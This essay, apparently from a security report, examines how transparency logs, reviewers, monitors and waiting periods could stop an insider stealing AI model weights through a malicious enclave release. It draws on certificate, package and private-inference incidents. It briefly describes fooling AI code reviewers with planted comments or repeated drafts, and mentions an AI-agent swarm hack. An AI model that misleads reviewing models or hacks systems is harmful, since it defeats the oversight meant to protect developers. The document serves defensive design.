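A developer may have a good internal log and say nothing about it, because describing it would help attackers a little. Outsiders can't tell that developer from one with no log. Publishing the names of the witnesses and the latest signed checkpoint would show that a log exists and reveal only how many entries it has.

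## Who reads the logs

Suppose the key service refuses every unlogged program, witnesses sign every checkpoint, and the engineer's entry comes with its source code. The theft still succeeds if nobody looks at the entry. The fourth premise is that somebody does, and looking involves three different jobs:

- A witness checks that the log has only grown. Witnesses would sign the checkpoint that contains the engineer's program, because nobody altered or removed anything.
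- A monitor looks for entries that nobody expected. A short program could raise an alarm over entry 8, the policy edit, because it takes the list of approved measurements from three to four.
- A reviewer judges whether an entry that everybody expected is malicious. For entry 7, that means reading 400 changed lines and asking why an error message includes the memory that holds the key.

People in the field use "auditor" for all three jobs, which can make a log sound better watched than it is. The jobs also produce different kinds of evidence. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains that someone who catches a log deleting an entry has cryptographic proof of it, but a suspicious certificate is not conclusive proof that anyone misbehaved.

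| | Witness | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Browser makers, among others | The website's owner, usually through a service | The owner, who knows what they ordered |
| Packages signed with Sigstore | Anyone who runs a monitoring program | The package's developer, if they run one | Whoever reads the source, often nobody |
| WhatsApp users' public keys | Cloudflare | The user | The user, who knows whether they changed phones |
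| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Researchers using Apple's tools | The same researchers | The same researchers, sometimes for a reward |
| NEAR AI's enclaves | The computers that run a public blockchain | A volunteer's daily check | Volunteers |

### Certificates and packages

The owner of a website can judge a certificate in seconds, so for certificates the hard part is monitoring the logs. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, note that a monitor has to run continuously and observe every entry. By 2019 that meant about five million records a day, or 28 gigabytes. Most owners leave this to a monitoring service and have to trust it to report every certificate for their site.

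Researchers who queried five such services in 2019 found that none guaranteed a complete list of a domain's certificates. For some domains, even the five lists combined were probably incomplete. The developer of Cert Spotter, one of the five, objected in *Reliability of Monitors* that the researchers had read only the first page of its multi-page answers, so at least some of the missing certificates were due to the researchers' mistake. A later trial compared six services over 52 days, using 8.26 million certificates for about 6,000 domains, and found 14 potential faults in their design or implementation. The services seem to miss certificates, though perhaps fewer than the 2019 results suggested.

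Treitz and Künnemann propose holding a monitor responsible by having it give the log a signed receipt for what it has read. If a rogue certificate turns up later, the owner can use the receipt to prove that the monitor saw it and did not report it. Getting the receipt to the owner is difficult, but the hypothetical developer could avoid this problem by having its key service require the monitor's receipt along with the inclusion proof.

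An owner who receives alerts may still not read them. Cloudflare, which offers certificate alerts to its customers, failed to notice twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued without permission for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 address. In September 2025, Cloudflare explained that it had too many certificates to review by hand and that it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were too noisy.

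For packages, Sigstore supplies rekor-monitor, a program that runs on a schedule. It checks that Rekor's latest checkpoint is consistent with the previous one and searches new entries for identities its user has listed, such as an email address or a build workflow. This would catch a thief who used a developer's signing key from an unfamiliar place, if the developer had set up the monitor. It would have done less against the TanStack attack of May 2026, in which the malicious packages came from the project's real release workflow. A monitor would have listed them under the expected identity, and a maintainer would have had to notice that nobody had planned those releases.

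The developer's weights log has neither problem, because it is short enough for a reader to compare every entry with the release calendar. A few automatic rules would also flag the oddities in the engineer's policy edits. But only a reviewer could catch an insider who knows the rules and complies with them, for example by waiting for a routine release, replacing the oldest measurement as usual, and leaving the new one on the list for the normal time.

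### Cloudflare and Apple

WhatsApp keeps a directory of its users' public keys, which is separate from the log for its AI service. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe how Cloudflare checks the directory:

1. WhatsApp adds a batch of changes and sends Cloudflare a counter, the directory's previous root hash and the new one.
2. Cloudflare checks that the counter follows the last one and that nobody has used the new hash before, then adds a timestamp and signs.
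3. Separately, because this takes more computing, Cloudflare downloads the changes and recalculates the tree to confirm that the new version properly extends the old one.

Cloudflare calls itself the auditor, but it does a witness's job and sees only hashes of the entries. Anyone can repeat its checks. If an attacker registered their own key under Alice's phone number, the directory would add a new version of her entry, just as it does when she replaces a lost phone. Cloudflare would sign the new version, because only Alice would know that she still had her phone.

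Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced software that lets outside researchers verify the log's consistency, list its releases, and modify a release to see how it behaves. Apple also pays them up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure of data, $100,000 for a way to run unattested code, $250,000 for access to a user's requests outside the protected system, and $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code.

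These rewards attract people who expect to find something. A researcher who spends a week on a release and finds it clean earns nothing, and Apple does not promise that anyone will read each release. The arrangement therefore helps more with accidental flaws, which may persist through many releases, than with a single malicious release that exists for an afternoon.

### What volunteers caught and missed in November 2026

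A few companies sell access to AI models that run in enclaves, and publish enough code and attestations for outsiders to check them. Several of these companies had security failures in November 2026. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026), one of the volunteers who read the code, describes what they had noticed beforehand.

teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July, dozens in all. NEAR AI runs its models with SGLang, an open-source program. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's control routes, the addresses an administrator uses to manage it, required no password. In September, it noted that only NEAR AI's proxy, which receives users' requests, stood between those routes and the outside.

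One route, meant for updating a model's weights, runs code contained in the data it receives. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker used a flaw in the proxy to reach a control route and ran malicious code inside the enclave. teemoon had missed both the flaw in the proxy and the route that could run code. Miller quotes teemoon's verdict that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain".

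NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to a vulnerability in SGLang and does not mention the missing password or the proxy. It confirms that the attacker ran code on one inference server and could have observed users' requests there on 8 November, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another system and accessed 18 AI agents that were not running in enclaves. NEAR AI serves open models, so it had no secret weights. The same access at the invented developer would have exposed the decrypted weights, and the log would have contained only approved releases.

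Reviewers had reason to examine this program closely. SC Media's *Significant security flaws flagged in LangSmith, SGLang* had reported flaws that might let attackers run code remotely, although these may not be the ones used against NEAR AI. teemoon, which makes an app that uses the service, found the weak point about three months before the attack but had no power to delay a release. A reviewer whose signature the key service requires could have insisted on a password.

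Venice resells models that run in other companies' enclaves, and encrypts the messages between the user and the enclave. The enclave encrypts its answer to a public key in the unencrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites that part of every request. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported this in November. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed it, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who built a program for encrypting requests to Venice.

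Researchers at the security company Dragos found the breach at Phala by planting canary tokens, not by reading code or logs. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that they hid these tokens, which were unique links and passwords, in two million prompts, sent the prompts to AI providers, and watched for anyone who used the tokens. They found breaches at three providers. None of the three had known, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

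OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then dropped three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name them, but links to an incident report by Phala. Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of the three. He attributes its breach to a server running in a developer bypass mode, which switched off the enclave's protection, and to an intrusion through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala's production traffic passing through software left in that mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

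An earlier incident at Phala resembles the engineer's theft more closely. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in its cloud service to add a malicious start-up script to some customers' enclaves, and the script may have read their decrypted secrets. Phala found and patched the flaw on 1 June.

Miller also monitors such changes automatically through his public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, which collects and checks several providers' attestations every day. In May 2026 it flagged that every model under Phala's own name started from a developer image that let the operator log in. This may or may not be the weakness behind the November breach. The only model that passed all the automatic checks at that time was Venice's, and Venice's encryption already had the flaw that KTibow would later report. According to the registry, a pass does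 not establish that a service is private.

Miller says that the only professional audit of this software was a 2025 review of dstack, the enclave system that NEAR AI and Phala build on, and that he knows of no bug bounty covering any of the providers. So this record is mostly the work of unpaid people in their own time. They were good at spotting individual weaknesses, but much worse at working out how an attacker could exploit several in sequence.

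### Why four reviewers may be little better than one

Suppose each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of finding a particular flaw. If four reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.76. If all four check the same things in the same way, the chance stays at 0.3.

Real reviewers are somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated. Suppose they share a checklist that has a 0.4 chance of leading them to the part of the program containing the flaw, and each reviewer who examines that part notices the flaw with probability 0.75. Each reviewer alone has a 0.3 chance of finding the flaw (0.4 × 0.75), but the group's chance can't exceed 0.4, however many reviewers there are.

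| Reviewers | Independent | Shared checklist | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The shared checklist also makes a clean result less reassuring. If serious flaws are rare, four clean reviews reduce the chance that a release has a serious flaw to about a quarter of its prior value when the reviewers are independent, but only to about 60% of it when they use the shared checklist. Anyone who counted Venice's four clean reviews as independent would therefore have been much too confident.

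The developer gains more from a second review method than from a third reviewer using the first. One reviewer can read the difference between the old source and the new. Another can ignore the source, run the release with a dummy key, provoke every error it can produce, and look for output that is longer or more random than before. The engineer's program hides the key in what looks like gibberish, which a code reader might take for diagnostics, but the second reviewer would see that the error messages had grown by 32 bytes or more.

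### Who would watch a weights log

At least one reviewer has to be beyond the insider's influence, have enough access to judge an entry, and have a reason to keep reading the log after a year in which nothing happened.

**A second internal team** has the best access, because it can read the source, run the release and ask the engineer questions. It is also the easiest to influence, especially if it shares a product deadline with the engineer. Its members are likely to get into trouble for delaying a launch and will almost never get credit for stopping a theft. A team that reports to the head of security and can block a release without giving the product side a reason would be in a much better position than teemoon was.

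**An outside auditor** does not report to the engineer's manager, but the developer usually pays for the audit. The market is young, and AVERI, an organisation led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, launched only in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Under AVERI's founding framework, which defines four levels of assurance, credible audits depend on deep access. Developers have been slow to specify that access. Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms. By November, OpenAI had brought in four groups. These groups assess models and safeguards, and an organisation that is good at this may have nobody who can read an inference server's code.

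**A government body** does not need the developer's fees and has its own reason to care if a rival state obtains the weights. An insider at the developer would have difficulty influencing it. But the state that recruited the insider may also try to recruit officials, and the body would need engineers who could earn several times as much at the developer. It might do better as a monitor than as a reviewer, checking that every entry has two approvals and a matching rebuild, and asking questions about any that do not.

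**AI reviewers** could read every release in full, at any hour, for little money by the developer's standards. There is some evidence that they can find planted flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had inserted into open-source programs. Models have improved a great deal since then. However, those flaws imitated ordinary programming errors, and nobody had tuned them to evade the systems looking for them.

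Investigators already have trouble with unreliable AI reviewers. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR had AI agents read most of this material, at a cost of about $400,000, and reported that they were often unreliable. It also had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and later to 400 million. Reading transcripts is a different task from reading code, but a developer's review team would depend on the developer in the same way if it used the developer's model through the developer's account.

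The engineer can practise on an AI reviewer, which is a large advantage over facing a human one. Anyone with access to the same model can submit drafts until one passes. The engineer may also be able to put text into the code, such as a comment or a file name, that leads the model to judge the code harmless. Ten copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so they are close to the last column of the table. The developer should therefore use models from at least two companies, run them on accounts that the inference team can't see, and keep the models' instructions private.

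AI reviewers also make the log's permanence more valuable. Because each entry identifies the exact source, the developer can have next year's model reread this year's releases, paying only for the computing. An engineer who is confident of getting past today's reviewers also has to get past future ones. By then the weights are gone, but the engineer may still work for the developer.

The developer can measure how well reviewers catch leaks, whoever the reviewers are. Every few weeks, someone outside the review team could submit a release with a planted leak, built so that it could only get a worthless key from the key service. This gives reviewers something to find and replaces the guessed catch rate of 0.3 with a measurement, though a rough one at first. If reviewers caught 6 of 20 planted leaks, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. The results would also show which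 kinds of leak reviewers miss, so the developer has to keep the results from the people who write the code.

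## How quickly a malicious release would be caught

If a reviewer finds the leak in the engineer's program only after the key service has released the key, it is too late to protect the weights. The fifth premise is therefore that either somebody raises the alarm before the service releases the key, or the prospect of exposure stops the engineer from trying.

The time it takes to detect a malicious release is the sum of four delays:

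```
detection time =   time until the entry is visible
                 + time until a monitor reads it
                 + time until the source or binary is available
                 + time until a reviewer finds the fault
```

Suppose the invented developer's log publishes a new checkpoint within a minute, a monitor reads new entries once a day, and the review team needs three days for each release. The engineer submits entry 8, the policy edit, at 18:02 UTC on Tuesday 17 November 2026. In the worst case, the monitor has just finished its daily run and reads the entry on Wednesday evening. The review team already has the source and finds the fault on Saturday evening. If the reviewers don't work at weekends, they find it on Monday, six days after the edit.

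If the reviewers are outsiders who get the source only after 90 days, the longest delay Apple allows itself, they receive it on 15 February 2027 and find the fault on 18 February.

| Delay | Source published at once | Source published after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Entry becomes visible | Under a minute | Under a minute |
| Monitor reads it | Up to 1 day | Up to 1 day |
| Source becomes available | None | 89 more days |
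| Reviewer finds the fault | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | About 4 days | About 93 days |

Both totals assume that the review finds the fault. If a reviewer has a 0.3 chance of finding it, they will miss it seven times in ten, and the theft will stay hidden until something else exposes it.

### Four days against half an hour

The key service accepts the fourth measurement at 18:05. Copying the two terabytes of weights at 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes, and the review takes more than 200 times as long. An engineer who starts copying at 18:05 finishes at about 18:32, roughly half an hour before entry 9 removes the measurement from the policy.

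If the engineer copied the encrypted weights in the weeks before the release, the theft is complete when the 32-byte key leaves the enclave, which could be seconds after the program starts. Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second would make a 2 TB copy take about 44 hours. But the limit does little against someone who copies a small part of the weights each night for months, and it doesn't stop a key that fits in one error message.

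The developer can easily shorten the four-day total. A monitor that reads the log every minute saves almost a day, and an AI reviewer might get through 400 changed lines in minutes. But even ten minutes is too long, because entry 8 takes effect after three minutes. A review is unlikely to finish before a program requests a key, so the developer has to make the key service wait for the review.

### How long real cases went unnoticed

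Experience with public logs shows how the delays add up in practice. In each case below, the evidence was in the log early, and the time before anyone noticed it ranged from days to years.

| Case | Earliest known entry | Noticed | Time unnoticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec's certificate for google.com | 14 September 2015 | By 18 September 2015 | At most 4 days | Google's use of the logs |
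| Certificates for jabber.ru | 18 April 2023 | 16 October 2023 | 181 days | One of the certificates expired |
| Certificates for 1.1.1.1 | 18 February 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 561 days | A post on a public forum |
| Malicious Go module | November 2021 | By 4 February 2025 | Over 3 years | A security company's research |

The certificate dates are dates of issue. Certificate logs typically have up to a day to publish an entry, which makes little difference to the last three gaps.

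Symantec issued a google.com certificate at about 19:20 GMT during what it described as internal testing, according to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). One Google log and one DigiCert log recorded it. Google announced the discovery four days later. The certificate was valid for only one day, so it had expired before the announcement, and an attacker who had it would have had time to use it.

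Chrome had required logging for this type of certificate, which involves stricter identity checks, only since January 2015. Mozilla dates Symantec's improper test certificates back to April 2009, so the practice had gone on for about six years. Logging also helped show the extent of the problem. Symantec first reported 23 test certificates, but Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google then found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". After a second audit, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

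Somebody obtained certificates for jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, and used them to intercept its users' connections. In *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*, ValdikSS (2023) confirms the interception from 21 July to 19 October 2023 and thinks it may have begun in April. The interceptors renewed one certificate on 13 October but let another expire three days later. An administrator investigated the resulting error message, checked the public logs, and found certificates that the service had never requested. ValdikSS notes that a free monitoring tool would have sent an email about the first of these certificates.

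Cloudflare missed Fina's twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 partly because its alerts were noisy and partly because its monitoring system did not raise alerts for certificates that name an IP address. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the first public report appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site, at 05:23 on 1 September 2025. Two people then sent reports through Cloudflare's official channel for security flaws, but staff misjudged both. The company began to respond on 3 September, more than two days after the first post. On the same day, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

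Fina had revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them. The invented engineer's measurement was also on the list for only an hour, and an entry that somebody quickly reverses may look like a corrected mistake. Much as the engineer would, Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing, that someone had made an error, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare cannot verify that the keys were destroyed.

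An attacker published a backdoored copy of a popular Go database package under a similar name. Go's tools download packages from a shared mirror, which kept the backdoored copy after the attacker changed the public repository to show a clean version. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, explains that people who installed the package still got the backdoor, even though it no longer appeared in the repository. The Go checksum database covers every public module, so it almost certainly had the hash of the malicious version from the start, but nobody had a reason to compare the two copies. The Go project published its *Vulnerability Report* (2025) a day after Boychenko's article. A weights log can avoid this problem if reviewers always read the copy of the source that the log entry identifies, not the engineer's current copy.

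#### Packages that many people install

Malicious software packages used to remain available for a long time. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that they were available for an average of 209 days before being publicly reported, with a median of 67 days and a maximum of 1,216. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) identified 339 new malicious packages, a fifth of which had been available for more than 400 days.

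Registries have become much faster at handling malware reports. In 2025, staff at the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main source of Python packages, handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). Those times exclude the period before someone reports a package. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024.

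In 2026, attackers used a stolen access token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), someone first reported the malicious versions 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that. By then, people had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, and 13 PyPI users had reported them.

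Those downloads help explain the speed, because thousands of people ran the malicious code and some of them noticed. Only the engineer runs the fourth program, so cases like LiteLLM are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a theft of weights. The Go module is a closer comparison, since few people had reason to look at it.

### Making the key service wait

Under a waiting period, the key service ignores a new measurement or policy until its entry is old enough and nobody has objected. With a wait of seven days it could work like this:

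1. The engineer submits the release and the policy edit. Witnesses sign a checkpoint that covers both entries and add the time.
2. Reviewers read the source, rebuild the program and run it with a worthless key.
3. Any reviewer who finds a problem adds a signed objection to the log.
4. After seven days the program asks for the real key. The key service checks that the entries were in a checkpoint that the witnesses signed at least seven days ago, and that the latest checkpoint extends it.
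5. The key service reads everything added since then. It releases the key only if there is no objection.

The key service has to get an entry's age from the witnesses. The engineer wrote the "submitted" line in entry 8 and could have put last month's date there. The host's clock is also unreliable, because an administrator could set it forward by a week. To protect the waiting period, a change that shortens it should itself have to wait seven days.

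A waiting period prevents theft only if detection takes less time than the wait. Seven days is enough for the four-day review, and just enough for the review delayed by a weekend. If reviewers get the source after 90 days, the wait has to be longer than 93 days, and a developer that releases every week would always have about thirteen releases waiting. Anyone expected to object before a release takes effect therefore needs the source on the first day.

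A longer wait also helps only while someone is still reviewing the release. If all the reviewers finish on the fourth day and miss the leak, waiting thirty days instead of seven gains nothing.

#### Evidence from package cooldowns

Package managers have adopted the same idea, usually called a "cooldown". The installer ignores any version published in the last few days, so that other people have time to find malware in it. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, has offered this option since July 2025. By 14 July 2026, it waited three days by default before proposing updates that do not fix a security flaw (Willison, 2026, *dependency-cooldowns*).

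The evidence that cooldowns work comes from reviews of past attacks. William Woodruff, a security engineer, examined ten and found that in eight the malicious version was available for less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* reviewed 21 well-known incidents and concluded that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, reduced the damage in two and made no difference in eight. The sample is informal and includes some incidents that did not involve package registries, which lowers the share blocked. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines who uses cooldowns and leaves their effectiveness to future studies.

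The eight failures matter more for model weights than the 11 successes, because an engineer who plants a leak in a routine release has more in common with the attackers in the failures. Most of the successes involved quick attacks by outsiders, often with stolen credentials. The failures include the XZ Utils backdoor, whose author had spent two years earning trust as a maintainer, the SolarWinds attack, which lasted about nine months, and a maintainer's sabotage of his own package. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system.

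*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns shift harm to others, because they depend on less careful people installing the new version first and getting hacked. The developer can't rely on this, because nobody else runs its enclave programs. If the fourth measurement is in the log for a week and no one reads the source, the developer learns nothing from the wait.

Reviewers can stand in for the first people to install a package by running each release with a dummy key. They would still miss a program that leaks only when given a particular prompt known to the engineer, and attackers on package registries already use triggers like this.

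#### Evidence from time locks

Some blockchain projects are run by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of the project's tokens vote on changes and a program carries them out. Many DAOs use a time lock, which delays approved changes.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes two projects that lacked an effective delay. At Beanstalk, no effective time lock followed the vote, so an attacker could temporarily acquire tokens, vote and leave within a single blockchain block. At UPCX, an attacker with administrative control made a malicious upgrade that took effect immediately. The UPCX case closely resembles entry 8, which takes effect three minutes after an administrator approves it.

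A delay helps little if nobody can stop the change. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes attempts to take over the treasury of Indexed Finance. The project escaped because the first attacker had bought too few tokens, and because of an improvised proposal that would have locked the funds permanently. It then gave control to a small group of former contributors who must sign together. The hypothetical developer should decide in advance who can object, and test that an objection stops the key service from applying the change.

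Attackers can also choose when the wait begins. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for the Cardano blockchain, points out that a proposer can submit a change during a holiday or a weekend, when few people vote. If the engineer submitted the fourth program on 24 December, a seven-day wait would end on New Year's Eve, after at most four working days and with half the review team away. The developer can count the wait in working days, and can also require a reviewer's signature so that no release goes out just because the wait has ended.

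### Urgent patches and emergency routes

A seven-day wait also delays security fixes by seven days. Critics of cooldowns often raise this objection, and *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that users often need such fixes promptly. If the flaw is in the program that holds the decrypted weights, the weights stay exposed during the wait.

The developer can sometimes respond to a flaw without new code. If the previous release doesn't have the flaw, the developer can go back to that release by removing the current one, which doesn't require a wait. It can also stop the affected service for a few days, which is expensive but may be worth it for the most capable models. When neither is possible, the developer needs an emergency route that skips most of the wait for new releases.

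Deciding which updates can skip a cooldown is easier for package tools. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip it for security updates by default, according to PyPI, and a published warning about the old version can establish that an update fixes a flaw. When a developer releases enclave software, the engineer who wrote the patch might also be the one who calls it urgent.

An emergency route with a shorter wait needs more approvers than the normal one. If an ordinary release needs two signatures and a one-week wait, an emergency release could need five signatures out of seven, with at least one from outside the company, and a two-hour wait. The key service should also page every reviewer as soon as the entry appears in the log. The approvers can read an emergency release properly only if it is small, so it should start from a release that has already completed its wait and change only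 what is needed to fix the flaw. They can read twenty changed lines in two hours, but not 400 lines described as a fix with some performance improvements.

An engineer who works on the inference program every day could still prepare an emergency by keeping quiet about a real flaw, then revealing it late one evening with a patch that also leaks the key. The approvers would be tired, the flaw would be real, and honest colleagues would be pressing them to sign. One defence is to have someone other than the person who reported the flaw write the patch.

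The developer should also count its emergency releases, which skip the waiting period. Two a year out of fifty releases seems reasonable, but if there were ten, a fifth of all releases would skip the wait and people would sign them out of habit.

A dishonest reviewer could also misuse the power to object by blocking a patch to keep a flaw open while an accomplice exploits it. The five emergency approvers could overrule the objection, and the log would record both the objection and their decision.

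### Whether the prospect of exposure deters

If detection comes too late to stop the theft, the argument for logging depends on deterrence. An insider who weighs costs and benefits will give up the plan if

```
chance of punishment  ×  loss if punished  >  gain from the theft
```

Suppose reviewers have a 0.3 chance of finding the leak, and investigators then have a 0.5 chance of proving that it was deliberate. The chance of punishment is 0.15, so the punishment has to be almost seven times as large as the gain to deter the thief. The log is permanent, which raises the chance somewhat because better reviewers may reread the entry years later. But a thief who sells the weights of a leading model might gain a great deal, and many people care little about a punishment that may come years from now.

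There is little evidence about whether logs act as a deterrent. Boing Boing (2017) reports that in October 2015 Symantec dismissed the employees responsible for its test certificates, so a log entry can have serious consequences for the people behind it. But those employees had issued the google.com certificate more than eight months after Chrome began to require logging for that type of certificate. The log did not deter them, perhaps because they saw nothing wrong with issuing a test certificate.

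Apple designs its service so that an attacker who wants one user's data has to attack widely enough that someone is likely to notice. That can deter an attacker who needs continued access, but someone stealing model weights needs the malicious release to start successfully only once, on one server, and can accept being discovered afterwards.

An engineer who plans to flee and has already booked a flight loses only a job if reviewers find the leak four days later. Arrest or extradition is still possible, unless the destination is the state that ordered the theft. If reviewers raised an alarm within an hour, the engineer might be stopped at the airport, even if it was too late to save the weights. The waiting period changes the plan much more, because the engineer would have to submit the program and then keep going to work for a week while colleagues read it. Fleeing early would draw attention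 to an entry that any reviewer could still block.

An insider whose family is under threat may fear the people making the threat more than prison, and exposure may not matter to those giving the orders. ValdikSS believes that the hosting companies Hetzner and Linode intercepted jabber.ru's traffic because the German police compelled them to, though this remains unconfirmed. If so, the presence in public logs of the certificates used for the interception deterred nobody. A waiting period makes coercion harder because the coercers have to keep control of their victim for a week, during which the victim has a chance to ask for help. They may also have to coerce a reviewer.

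A log entry does little to deter an outsider who publishes with stolen credentials, because it names the account's owner. According to Datadog Security Labs, on 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a very widely used JavaScript package, and published malicious versions at 00:21 and 01:00 UTC. A log of those releases would have named the maintainer.

The real owner of the account is the best monitor because they know whether they submitted the release. The developer should send every log entry to the person whose signature it carries, by a route that doesn't depend on the laptop or password used to submit the release. A seven-day wait before the release takes effect gives the owner plenty of time to object. If there is no wait, even an immediate message would probably be too late unless the owner saw it right away.

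An insider could disguise the leak as careless programming. Accidental flaws can last for years. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the release of a vulnerable version on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and the publication of the flaw. The median was similar for severe and minor flaws. These are mostly programs that nobody was paid to review, so a diligent team should do better, but a week's wait is short compared with 71 months. If reviewers find the leak, the engineer can call it a mistake and may get a reprimand instead of a prison sentence.

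The developer can make the excuse less believable in advance by confining the key to one small module that rarely changes and having the build fail if any other code reads the memory that holds it. The engineer's 400-line performance fix would then fail to build. To get it through, the engineer would have to change the module or ask for an exemption, and explain to a reviewer why faster batching requires access to the key.
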